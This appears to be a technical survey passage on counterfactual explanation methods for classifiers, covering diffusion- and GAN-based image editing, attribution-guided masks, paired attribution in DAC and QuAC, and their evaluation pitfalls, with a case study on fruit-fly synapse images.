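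However, encoding an image loses detail. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that a compact code leaves out unusual features, which the generator then can't restore. The image can therefore change before the search begins. A user should compare the counterfactual with an image decoded from the unedited starting code, because a comparison with the original mixes changes from encoding with changes from the search.

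Zaher and colleagues describe two ways the search can go wrong. Equal steps in the latent space can change the image by very unequal amounts, so the search may drift into codes that decode to implausible images. The search also follows the local gradient, which may lead to the nearest adversarial image instead of a meaningful one. A powerful generator makes this second failure more likely because it can reproduce very subtle patterns.

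Their remedy optimises a whole path of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$. It begins at the input and ends at a real image of the target class, and the program minimises

$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\|^2$$

where $h_k$ gives the activations in layer $k$ of a separate network with adversarial training, and $w_k$ corrects for the size of the layer. Next, the program frees the end of the path and adds the classification loss. From time to time it moves the end to the point nearest the input that the classifier already puts in the target class. Adversarial training makes the separate network insensitive to faint patterns, which helps keep the path away from adversarial images. The drawback is that if the explained classifier really does rely on a faint pattern, this method will tend to hide it.

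Training a good generator for every dataset takes a lot of compute. In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) avoid this by using large pretrained generative models as they are.

### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier

Jeanneret and colleagues introduced DiME, the first method to make counterfactual images with a diffusion model. It adds noise to the image for 60 of a possible 200 steps, few enough to preserve the coarse layout. It then removes the noise step by step, using the classifier's gradient to steer the result towards the target class.

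The difficulty is that the classifier learned from clean images, and its gradient on a noisy one is nearly useless. At each step $t$, DiME therefore makes a temporary copy of the noisy image $z_t$, removes all the noise from it to get a clean image $x_t$, and computes the gradient there. The loss $L$ combines the classification loss with penalties for moving away from the original. The next image comes from a normal distribution with a shifted mean:

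$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\nabla_{x_t} L,\;\; \Sigma(z_t)\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts, and $\alpha_t$ measures how much of the original signal remains. The factor $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ comes from the rule for adding noise, $z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_t + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, in which a change to $z_t$ corresponds to a change $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ times as large in $x_t$. With this shortcut, DiME doesn't have to compute gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, which would take too much memory. If the classifier doesn't put the finished image in another class, DiME starts again with more weight on the classification loss, and stops after three attempts.

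On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, DiME changed the classifier's prediction of whether the person was smiling for 97.6% of faces and whether they were young for 98.9%. In a smaller test, DiME converted 97.9% of faces when it computed the gradient using the clean copies, but only 19.7% when it computed the gradient directly from the noisy image. Adding and removing noise without steering converted 8.6%. Some conversions therefore don't depend on the classifier's gradient, so a careful user will run the unsteered version as a control. DiME also distorts objects that its diffusion model reproduces badly, such as hands and pendants.

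The clean copies make DiME slow. The copy at step 59 takes 59 passes through the diffusion model, the next one 58, and so on down to 1, for a total of 1,770. The 60 steered steps bring the total to 1,830, close to the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report for one explanation.

A successor called FastDiME estimates the clean image in one pass by subtracting the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$:

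$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use the same estimate in *MaskDiME* and report that it runs more than 30 times as fast as DiME. They say that methods built on Stable Diffusion typically take a lot of computing time or need extra tuning of the text input.

### Decoding the classifier's own features

The methods described so far search among the generator's codes or noisy images. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the classifier's last layer of features. Its method, Mirror-CFE, first finds which features would change the decision, then trains a decoder to generate the corresponding image.

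The first part is plain geometry. The classifier turns an image into a feature vector $z_s$ and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features. The source class $s$ and the target class $t$ have equal scores on a flat boundary, where $w^\top z + b = 0$, with $w = W_t - W_s$ and $b = b_t - b_s$. Mirror-CFE moves the features straight towards this boundary and out the other side:

$$z_k = z_s - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z_s + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

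The published formula leaves out one division by $\|w\|$, so it is exact only when $w$ has length 1. At $k = 0.5$ the features lie on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ they reach the mirror image of the starting point, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. For example, if the classifier initially gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and "9" a probability of 0.1, the probability of "9" is 0.5 at $k = 0.5$, about 0.61 at $k = 0.6$ and 0.9 at $k = 1$. Decoding the features at many values of $k$ gives an animation from one class to the other.

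Drawing the image is harder. Training penalises the decoder if the classifier's output for the drawn image differs from the output computed for $z_k$, and a discriminator penalises unrealistic results. When Chowdhury and colleagues also penalised every difference from the original image, the decoder learned to make adversarial examples. They replaced that penalty with one that keeps the ratios of distances between images similar to the ratios of distances between their features. The classifier's features lack fine detail, so the decoder also receives features from earlier layers, and a class activation map (a relative of Grad-CAM) limits where the decoder can change them. On photographs of faces, removing that limit reduced the share of generated images that the classifier put in the target class from 94% to 78%.

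On average, the probabilities were within 3 percentage points of the intended ones. But Chowdhury and colleagues describe several of their example images from just past the boundary as adversarial, including pictures of clothing and blood cells. Visible changes appeared only further along the path. Using the classifier's features therefore guarantees a meaningful change in feature space, but the decoder can still produce that change by altering the pixels invisibly. The method also requires a particular pooling layer, which is rare in transformers, and a new decoder for each classifier.

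### Deciding whether to accept the result

A counterfactual has to pass several checks at once, because each is easy to pass alone. These are some of Chowdhury and colleagues' results on handwritten digits, with Mirror-CFE's images taken from just past the boundary. C3LT learns a transformation in a GAN's latent space, and ExpGAN fills in a masked region. Distance is the average change in pixel value, and lower is better for both distance and FID, the Fréchet inception distance:

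| Method | In target class | In target class after blurring | Distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 2% | 15% | 0.08 | 1.96 |
| ExpGAN | 100% | 61% | 0.25 | 26.22 |
| C3LT | 100% | 79% | 0.17 | 8.95 |
| Mirror-CFE | 100% | 99% | 0.16 | 3.25 |

REVISE has the best distance and realism scores because it hardly changed most digits, and the classifier put almost none of them in the target class. The 9.8% failure rate that REVISE reports is far below the actual rate. A user should run the classifier on every finished image and count any image outside the target class as a failure.

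Leaving out failures also inflates the other scores. Jeanneret and colleagues reran DiVE, an earlier latent search whose paper gave no conversion rate, and found that it had converted only 44.6% of faces on the smiling task. After they gave it more steps, it converted 92.0%. But a face-recognition network then matched only 73.4% of the counterfactuals to the right person, compared with 97.3% in the original results, evidently because the extra conversions required bigger changes.

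Comparing a set of counterfactuals with their own originals gives a low FID, the realism score, almost automatically, because each counterfactual shares most of its pixels with its original. A fairer comparison uses counterfactuals made from half of the photographs and compares them with the other half. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) lists both scores for ACE, another diffusion method. On one set of faces, the FID was 3.2 with the ordinary comparison and 20.2 with the split one. Part of the gap probably comes from the smaller samples, which raise FID.

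Blurring an image tests for adversarial changes because it removes faint patterns but leaves visible ones. In the table, many of ExpGAN's and C3LT's images fail this test. However, 99% of Mirror-CFE's clothing and blood-cell images from just past the boundary passed it, even though Chowdhury and colleagues saw adversarial examples in these groups. Since the test can miss adversarial changes, someone still has to look at the images.

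Many papers also count how many other attributes of a face changed, and treat a low number as good. Jeanneret and colleagues object that a classifier may have learned to associate smiling with high cheekbones, for example, and a counterfactual that reflects what it learned should then change both. They propose comparing the changes with the correlations in the dataset's labels. But this comparison favors counterfactuals that match the data, and the classifier may have learned only some of the data's correlations.

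### Letting an attribution map choose where to edit

Another method first computes an attribution map, then uses it to choose where the generator may make changes. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, did this for text. In one example, a classifier is given a letter whose writer promises to meet Ann "at the train station", and it predicts that she will travel by train. MiCE changes the phrase to "at your home on foot", and the prediction changes to "on foot".

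MiCE first trains a language model, T5, to restore hidden words in a text from the remaining words and the class label. To choose the words, it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each word's numerical representation and hides the 20 to 55% with the largest gradients. To edit a text, MiCE again hides the words with the largest gradients but gives T5 the label of the target class. T5 generates 15 versions for each amount of hidden text, and MiCE uses binary search to look for the smallest amount that changes the classifier's prediction. If necessary, MiCE repeats the process on the three most promising versions.

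Ross and colleagues compared this with hiding words at random:

| Task | Converted, gradient | Converted, random | Words changed, gradient | Words changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 96.8% | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Reading questions | 91.5% | 79.9% | 33.1% | 44.0% |

The gradient map made the edits about a quarter to a third smaller, which is good evidence that it identifies useful words, but T5 could move every film review into the other class without it. The target label mattered more. When T5 got no label in either stage, it changed 36.9% of the words in a review, even with the gradient map. The edits therefore depend largely on what T5 has learned about how positive and negative reviews sound. Each edit took about 15 seconds.

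*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) argues that an editing method should never be free to change the whole image. In its example, an earlier method turned a photograph of a jay into one of a bulbul, another kind of bird. The method changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered.

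The RCSB method starts with an IG map. It divides the image into square cells, for example 16 pixels wide, adds up the absolute scores in each cell and keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the image, such as 5%. Selecting individual pixels would give scattered dots, but cells can cover part of an object, such as a squirrel's head in one example. An inpainting model then refills the selected cells while the classifier's gradient steers it towards the target class, leaving every other pixel unchanged.

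Sobieski and colleagues say that one can then state "with certainty" what the new prediction is based on. The edit does show which region changed the prediction, but not which feature of that region, because the shape, colour and texture of a head can all change together. It also doesn't prove that the map was right, since editing another region might have worked too. Repeating the edit in random regions of the same size would test this, as the random masks did for MiCE. Editing only 5% of the picture also can't show that a classifier relies on the lighting or blur of the whole scene.

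A fixed region can also become outdated as the image changes. MaskDiME recomputes its region at every denoising step from the classifier's current gradient. It selects the top 5% of pixels for smiling and the top 10% for age, because age affects more of the face. It then widens the selected areas slightly and restores the original image outside them, with the appropriate amount of noise.

*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* does without a diffusion model. It edits the code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, in two rounds. The first round changes the code freely for up to 25 steps and adds up the gradients along the way. After smoothing and thresholding, this sum becomes a mask, and the second round starts again but edits only inside it. The paper tested variants on 100 photographs from a task that turns zebras into sorrel horses and the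 reverse:

| What the program edits | Mask | Converted | FID | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 99% | 82.7 | 0.74 |
| Pixels | IG | 95% | 26.8 | 0.97 |
| Code | None | 100% | 70.1 | 0.74 |
| Code | IG | 100% | 60.2 | 0.79 |
| Code | Summed gradients | 99% | 48.6 | 0.95 |

The mask from summed gradients made the edits to the code more realistic and much closer to the original, with almost no drop in conversions. The pixel edits with an IG mask have the best FID and similarity, yet the paper describes edits in pixel space as full of artefacts and without meaning. This is the adversarial problem again, and such edits do well on the standard scores. On CelebA's smiling task, the method converted every face, but its FID was 9.8, compared with 3.2 for DiME and 3.0 for RCSB. Working without a strong generative model evidently makes the results somewhat less realistic.

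### Explaining a classifier or showing a disease

Some generators learn only from labelled images, without any information from a classifier. VA-GAN, an early method by Baumgartner and colleagues, learns a map of changes that turns a diseased scan into a healthy-looking one. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) builds on VA-GAN with a cycle-consistent GAN that produces a healthy version of a scan and a map of the changes. Murtaza criticises VA-GAN because nothing in its training makes the healthy version match the patient's own anatomy, so ordinary differences between people show up as disease.

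Murtaza compared the maps with outlines of the diseased areas. The score is the area that map and outline share, divided by the area that they cover together:

| Method | Tuberculosis | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 32.3% | 54.7% |
| VA-GAN | 29.2% | 89.5% |
| Murtaza's GAN | 74.7% | 91.4% |

(VA-GAN's tuberculosis score is hard to reconcile with the paper's other measure of overlap, which puts it ahead of Grad-CAM.)

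These are good results for finding disease, but they don't show that the GAN explains a classifier better than Grad-CAM does. Murtaza says the aim is to explain model decisions, but criticises Grad-CAM for covering only the features that a classifier needs. An explanation of the classifier should cover only those features. If a classifier recognises tumours by their bright rim, its map should show the rim, and would therefore score badly against an outline of the whole tumour. Murtaza's GAN would produce the same map for every classifier, including one with random weights.

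A generator trained on labels suits a doctor who wants to know what a disease looks like, or a researcher looking for signs that nobody has noticed.

### Explaining one black box with another

Kelly and colleagues object to the whole approach because a GAN or diffusion model is as opaque as the classifier, so a user can't easily tell whether a change in the image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned about normal images, or an artefact of the optimisation. They add that generators need a lot of data, which is often scarce in medicine, and that the most realistic counterfactual isn't necessarily the most informative for someone auditing a model.

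Their own method has no generator. Suppose a classifier finds no tumour in a brain scan, and a doctor wants to know what would have changed its answer. The preparation uses a program called ReX on training scans that the classifier labels "tumour". ReX covers different combinations of regions with a constant value, keeps the combinations that preserve the label, and subdivides them until it has a minimal set of pixels that suffices for the decision. A stricter variant also requires that covering those pixels alone changes the decision. The method then takes these steps:

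1. Find the tumour scan closest to the doctor's scan in pixel distance.
2. List the brightness values of the pixels that ReX selected in it.
3. Place a small rectangle on the doctor's scan, either where those pixels were or where the doctor chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list, a little at a time, and run the classifier after each move.
5. If the changes reach a distance limit without success, try a larger rectangle.
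6. Once the classifier answers "tumour", smooth the rectangle's outline.

With the stricter pixel sets, the method converted 85% of 560 brain scans within a fixed limit on perceptual distance. The GAN and a diffusion model converted fewer within the same limit. The method converted 67% of skin lesion images within a similar limit, although both generative methods converted more when they could make larger changes. The procedure gives the same result every time, and a user can trace every new pixel value to a particular training scan.

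A generator does influence which changes a user sees, as the objection says. It can add irrelevant changes, and it will leave out cues it can't draw. But anyone can check whether the class has really changed by running the classifier on the finished image. Users can also measure the generator's influence. Running DiME without steering gives the rate at which images change class by accident, and using a second generator of a different kind shows which changes recur.

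Methods without a generator also rely on assumptions. ReX covers regions with a constant value, which has all the problems of grey patches. Kelly and colleagues' method copies brightness values but not their arrangement, so the edited area may not look like a tumour, and the classifier's output on such an image may be erratic. They accept this because an audit should reveal when a meaningless change produces a diagnosis. Their method is the better choice for that purpose, but a doctor who wants to know which signs of disease the classifier responds to in ordinary scans still needs realistic images.

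## Attributing the decision to the differences between an image and its generated counterpart

A generated image can differ from its original in ways that don't affect the classifier. Some researchers still subtract one image from the other and use the whole difference as the explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer*, for example, a GAN turned a record of brain activity during a movement task into one resembling activity during an emotion task, and the difference between the two served as the explanation.

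Sobieski and colleagues limit such irrelevant changes by choosing a region first and generating only inside it. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (DAC; Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) instead lets a GAN change any part of the image, then uses an attribution map to pick out the changes that affected the classifier.

### From two images to one mask

DAC explains why a classifier put an image $x$ in a source class $s$ instead of a target class $t$. It has six steps:

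1. Train a cycle-consistent GAN to translate images between the two classes.
2. Translate $x$ into a generated image $x'$. Discard the pair if the classifier gives $x'$ a probability below 0.8 for class $t$.
3. Compute an attribution map from the two images together.
4. Threshold the map at a series of values. A high threshold selects only the top-scoring pixels, and lower thresholds give larger masks.
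5. For each mask, copy the masked region of $x$ into $x'$. The result is a hybrid image.
6. Run the classifier on every hybrid, and keep the mask that best combines a small size with a large effect.

If the mask $m$ is 1 inside the selected region and 0 outside it, the hybrid image and its effect on the source class are

$$x_H = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot x', \qquad \Delta(m) = f_s(x_H) - f_s(x')$$

where $f_s$ is the probability of the source class. An empty mask leaves the generated image as it was, so its effect is 0. A full mask restores the original.

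The program also closes small gaps in each mask and blurs its edge to hide the seam. The blur has a standard deviation of 11 pixels, which is wide for a 128 × 128 image, so a mask can't isolate a detail only a few pixels across.

### Paired attribution formulas

Ordinary input times gradient multiplies the gradient by each pixel's distance from zero. The paired version uses the distance between the two images instead. Close to $x'$, the target score is roughly linear:

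$$f_t(x) \approx f_t(x') + \sum_u (x_u - x'_u)\,\frac{\partial f_t(x')}{\partial x_u}$$

Each pixel $u$ therefore contributes about $(x'_u - x_u)$ times its gradient to the rise in the target score between $x$ and $x'$. DAC uses the size of this contribution and ignores its sign:

$$\text{paired input times gradient}_u = \left|(x'_u - x_u)\,\frac{\partial f_t(x')}{\partial x_u}\right|$$

Suppose a GAN raises one pixel in a cell's membrane from 0.2 to 0.7, and one pixel in the gap between two cells from 0.4 to 0.5. The classifier's gradients at these pixels are 0.2 and 5, so the membrane pixel gets a credit of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the gap pixel gets 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Subtracting the images would rank the membrane pixel first, but the paired map ranks the gap pixel first because the classifier is far more sensitive to it.

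A single gradient can miss a change because of saturation, so paired IG averages the gradient along the straight line between the images:

$$\text{paired IG}_u = (x'_u - x_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_t\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha$$

By completeness, these scores sum to $f_t(x') - f_t(x)$. Paired DeepLIFT likewise uses the other image of the pair as its reference.

Paired Grad-CAM compares feature maps instead of pixels. It multiplies the change in each feature map $A^k$ by the gradient at the generated image:

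$$\text{paired Grad-CAM} = \left|\,U\sum_k \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial A^k}\bigg|_{x'}\odot\big(A^k(x') - A^k(x)\big)\right|$$

Here $U$ enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image. Ordinary Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, but the paired version takes the absolute value, so it also marks places where the GAN's changes lowered the target score.

### Choosing a mask and scoring a map

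To choose a mask, DAC minimises the fraction of the image that the mask covers, minus the score change:

$$m_{\min} = \arg\min_m\; |m| - \Delta(m)$$

Suppose a program tests three masks from one map:

| Mask size | Score change | Size minus change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.75 |
| 10% | 0.88 | −0.78 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.07 |

DAC keeps the 10% mask because it has the lowest value. The rule arbitrarily gives 1% of the image the same weight as one percentage point of probability. If area counted double, DAC would keep the 5% mask, whose value would be −0.70, compared with −0.68 for the 10% mask.

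The DAC score evaluates the whole map. It is the area under the curve of score change against mask size, and higher is better. Joining the point (0, 0) and the three masks with straight lines gives

$$\tfrac{0.05}{2}(0+0.80) + \tfrac{0.05}{2}(0.80+0.88) + \tfrac{0.90}{2}(0.88+0.93) \approx 0.88$$

The DAC score resembles the insertion score, except that the pixels are put back into a realistic image instead of a blurred one. A DAC score means little without a comparison, because even a map of random numbers gets around 0.4 to 0.5.

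### QuAC copies in the opposite direction

Adjavon and colleagues published a successor, Quantitative Attribution with Counterfactuals (QuAC), in December 2024. *What's in a QuAC?*, by the Funke Lab, which developed both methods, describes how the new method works. QuAC generates images with a StarGAN, a single network that converts images between several classes, and tries 100 thresholds for each attribution method.

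QuAC copies part of the generated image into the original, whereas DAC does the opposite. QuAC's hybrid is therefore mostly a real photograph, without the GAN's accidental changes outside the mask. QuAC presents this hybrid, rather than the GAN's raw output, as the counterfactual image.

The required mask can depend on which image the pixels are copied into. Suppose either a red head or a red tail is enough for a classifier to recognise a bird species, and a GAN has turned both brown. Copying the red head back into the generated image restores the classification, so DAC's mask needs to cover only the head. Copying the brown head into the original doesn't change the classification because the tail is still red, so QuAC's mask must cover both. If the classifier instead requires both a red head and a red tail, DAC's mask must cover both and QuAC's only one. A user can run the test in both directions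 to find out whether the classifier has a backup cue.

The formulas also differ, though less than they appear to. QuAC's version of paired IG starts at the generated image, ends at the original and explains the source class:

$$(x_u - x'_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_s\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha$$

This follows the same line as DAC's formula, but in the opposite direction. With only two classes, $f_s = 1 - f_t$, so the gradient and the distance both change sign and the two maps are identical. With more classes, the maps can differ, because a change may lower the source class's probability by raising that of a class other than the target.

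According to Funke Lab's *Interacting with QuAC results*, the software keeps the best attribution method for each image and sorts the explanations by score. This is a sensible way to find clear examples quickly, but the top-ranked explanations make the method look better than it is on a typical image.

### What the paired maps add

Eckstein and colleagues tested DAC on four sets of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits. In Disc-A, the classifier decides whether the number of triangles is even or odd, and in Disc-B, it decides which of three shapes is missing. The last set contains electron microscope images of synapses (the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to each other) in a fruit fly's brain. The classifier recognises which neurotransmitter (signalling chemical) each synapse releases, which human experts can't reliably do.

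These are the DAC scores for VGG classifiers:

| Map | Synapses | MNIST | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired IG | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| IG | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Paired DeepLIFT | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Paired Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Plain image difference | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
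| Random map | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Every attribution map that compares an image with its generated counterpart does better than the ordinary version of that map. The gap is large on the two datasets of shapes, where an ordinary map has nothing sensible to highlight because neither an even number of triangles nor the absence of a square can be traced to particular pixels. When the generated counterpart has one triangle more or fewer, the map can highlight the triangle that differs.

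The plain difference between the images is a more revealing comparison because it uses no information from the classifier. It tied the best method on MNIST at 0.84 and matched paired IG on the two sets of shapes. There the GAN changed little that was irrelevant, so subtracting the images was enough. With a ResNet classifier on MNIST, the difference scored 0.83, higher than every paired map, and paired Grad-CAM scored 0.44, just below a random map.

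Attribution clearly helps on the synapse images, where paired IG beats the plain difference by 0.12 and paired DeepLIFT by 0.16, though paired Grad-CAM falls slightly short of it. So the case for adding attribution to a generated pair depends mostly on one dataset and two attribution methods. That dataset is also the only one of the four with complex natural images, and its images are the most like those people would want explained.

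The DAC score favours paired maps. Copying a pixel that is the same in both images changes nothing, so an ordinary map loses points whenever it highlights something the GAN did not change. Suppose a classifier relies on a synapse's shape and texture, and the GAN changes only the texture. An ordinary map that highlights the shape is right about the classifier but gets a lower DAC score. On synapses, paired IG scores 0.19 higher than ordinary IG, and the plain difference between the images achieves 0.07 of that gain on its own.

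A fairer test would multiply each ordinary map by the absolute difference between the images before scoring it. Both maps would then include the same information about where the images differ, so any remaining gap in scores would come from the paired formula.

### Finding the signs of a neurotransmitter

Biologists have used electron microscopes to map the connections between a fruit fly's nerve cells, but the images don't directly show which neurotransmitter a cell releases. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a network to distinguish six neurotransmitters. It correctly classified 87% of individual synapses, and 94% of nerve cells when the predictions for all of a cell's synapses were combined by vote.

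The researchers wanted to know which image features the network used to tell neurotransmitters apart. Ordinary attribution maps highlighted areas that were too large and variable to interpret, so the researchers used DAC with paired DeepLIFT, and a person inspected the resulting image pairs. They kept a feature only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For example, translating a GABA synapse to acetylcholine brightened the cleft, the narrow gap between the two cells, and translating acetylcholine to GABA darkened it. They found at least one such feature for each of the 15 pairs of neurotransmitters.

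Then they checked the features without the GAN. Annotators who did not know the predicted class outlined structures in 222 original images of acetylcholine, GABA and glutamate synapses. The measurements confirmed three differences:

- Acetylcholine synapses have a brighter cleft than those of GABA or glutamate.
- Glutamate synapses have larger vesicles, the small sacs that hold the neurotransmitter, than GABA synapses.
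- Glutamate synapses have a darker T-bar, a structure at the release site, than acetylcholine synapses.

This is good evidence that the differences are real, because the annotators measured images that the GAN had no part in making. The average difference in vesicle diameter was smaller than a pixel, so a person comparing unmatched images would be unlikely to have found it. However, the statistical test for vesicles treated all 4,264 as independent, although many came from the same synapse, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The blind check also covered only three of the six neurotransmitters.

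The measurements show that the classes differ in these features, but not that the classifier uses each one. The hybrid images show that the masked regions matter to the classifier. Masking a region around the cleft captures the cleft's brightness and length together with whatever lies next to it, so the combined evidence makes brightness a likely cue but doesn't prove that the classifier uses it.

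The classifier also mislabelled most synapses of Kenyon cells, which help a fly process smells. It predicted dopamine, but these cells release acetylcholine. People who use the predictions can correct them, as *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* does for about 1,600 of these cells. To investigate the error, the Funke Lab researchers used QuAC to translate images of the misclassified synapses from dopamine to acetylcholine, and recorded the changes in 100 high-scoring explanations. Several changes were common, and three of them matched features that distinguish the two neurotransmitters in correctly classified synapses.

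They conclude that Kenyon cells really look more like the dopamine synapses in the training data than the acetylcholine ones. That may be right, but finding the same features again is partly to be expected, because the GAN learned what separates dopamine from acetylcholine and would tend to make the same changes to any image it converts. The high scores do show that these changes are enough to reverse the classifier's mistake.

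Measuring the original Kenyon cell images would be a stronger test. The researchers propose another that doesn't need a GAN. In flies, synapses with longer clefts have more receiving cells, which can be counted using the existing map of the fly's brain. If Kenyon cells have about as many receiving cells per synapse as dopamine cells do, the resemblance is real.

### Images and cues that drop out

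Discarding failed conversions makes the remaining pairs easier to interpret, but the results describe only the images that the GAN could convert. Suppose the GAN converts 40 of 100 synapses, all of them with an unusually bright cleft. A user would infer from the explanations that the classifier relies on the cleft, but would learn nothing about the other 60 synapses. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say that DAC is unsuitable when every image needs an explanation. Users should at least report the conversion rate and compare the discarded images with the rest.

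QuAC reduces the losses by sometimes generating several versions of an image until the classifier assigns one to the target class. More attempts make it more likely that a version will cross the decision boundary because of an accidental pattern, so a version that succeeds only on the twentieth attempt is worth checking more closely.

The GAN can also miss a class difference. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator reproduces only some of the variety in its training data. If acetylcholine synapses come in two forms and the GAN generates only one, no pair will contain the other form's features. Attribution can't recover them, because every paired map in DAC starts from differences between the two images or their feature maps. The classes must also look fairly similar. Eckstein and colleagues doubt that translating a mouse into a tree would produce anything meaningful.

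DAC requires too much compute for many tasks because it trains one GAN for every pair of classes. Ten digits require 45 GANs, and six neurotransmitters require 15. Each GAN took about five days to train on one GPU. In total, the experiments used about 320 GPU-days for GAN training, compared with 15 for all the attribution maps and masks. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet would require 499,500 GANs, which would take about 2.5 million GPU-days at the same rate. QuAC avoids this growth by using a single StarGAN, but that one network has to learn all the translations.

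### Whether the hybrid test escapes the impossibility theorem

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what a user can infer from a complete and linear attribution map alone. Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They changed single pixels in small steps, recorded the classifier's output and checked whether attribution maps had predicted the effect. On images, IG, SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did about as well as random guessing.

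The theorem also covers paired IG, except when the baseline value of a feature lies within the range of changes that the user asks about. A black baseline rarely falls within that range, but a generated one may. For example, the proof doesn't apply if the GAN changed a pixel by 0.02 and the user asks about changes of up to 0.05. Paired IG may still fail in such cases, but the theorem doesn't prove that it can.

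The hybrid test avoids the theorem in a different way. It runs the classifier to measure effects such as "restoring this region raises the class probability by 0.88". The attribution map only proposes regions to test, so a bad map leads to masks that are larger than necessary but can't make the measured effect wrong. This is close to the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

The test covers only one region of one image, with one particular replacement. The chosen mask also may not be the smallest possible, because the program tests only masks made by thresholding its maps.

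Hybrids can also be unrealistic even when both source images look real. Half of a triangle may end up next to empty background, and the classifier's output on such an image may be erratic. A simple control is to copy regions of the same size that scored low on the map. If those also change the class, the seams or the mixture may be causing the change, and the mask explains little about the decision.

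### Pairing two real photographs

A user without a good generator can compare the image with a real photograph from the other class, but the two photographs also differ in pose, background and lighting. Paired IG would assign attribution to all of these differences, and copying a patch between the same positions in two bird photographs might put a wing where a beak should be.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, therefore swap features inside the network. Their method stops the classifier at a late convolutional layer, where each image is a grid of cells, and stores the features $F(x)$ with one row for each cell. It then replaces some cells of the original with cells from the other photograph:

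$$F^* = (1-a)\odot F(x) + a\odot P\,F(x')$$

The vector $a$ marks the cells to replace, and the matrix $P$ rearranges the other photograph's cells, so a beak on the left of one photograph can replace a beak on the right of another. The aim is to change the decision with as few replacements as possible.

A greedy search tries every possible swap, makes the one that most increases the target class's probability, and repeats until the decision changes. On a 7 × 7 grid, this means trying 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps each round. A faster version that uses gradient descent found the same solution for 80% of bird photographs. In one example, the search matched the beak of a crested auklet with that of a red-faced cormorant.

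Each swap tests the classifier directly, much as a hybrid image does. However, the mixed grid doesn't correspond to any picture a person could look at, and the later layers may never have received such a combination. Each cell also depends on a larger area of the photograph than the box that marks it.

The best swap can be one that makes no sense to a person, such as replacing a wing with a head. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) adds a second network that estimates whether two cells show the same body part, and the search favours swaps that match. The search considers only the most similar 10% of cell pairs, so it is about ten times as fast and can use several photographs of the target class. The swaps are easier to understand, and their effect on the classifier is still real. But the method tends to hide cases where the classifier does treat a head as a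 good substitute for a wing, which a developer would want to know about.

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, avoid the search altogether by multiplying three attribution maps of the same photograph:

$$d = a(f_s)\cdot\big(\max a(f_t) - a(f_t)\big)\cdot a(c)$$

Here $a(f_s)$ and $a(f_t)$ are the maps for the source and target classes, and $a(c)$ is a map for the classifier's confidence $c$. The product is high only where the evidence supports the source class, doesn't support the target class and makes the classifier confident. Suppose a classifier sees a cardinal, and the target class is the summer tanager, another red bird. The red breast scores 0.9 for cardinal, 0.8 for tanager and 0.9 for confidence. If the highest tanager score in the image is 1, the product is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.9 ≈ 0.16. The cardinal's black face scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, which gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 ≈ 0.65.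 SCOUT then does the same for a photograph of a tanager, with the classes reversed, and displays the two highlighted regions side by side.

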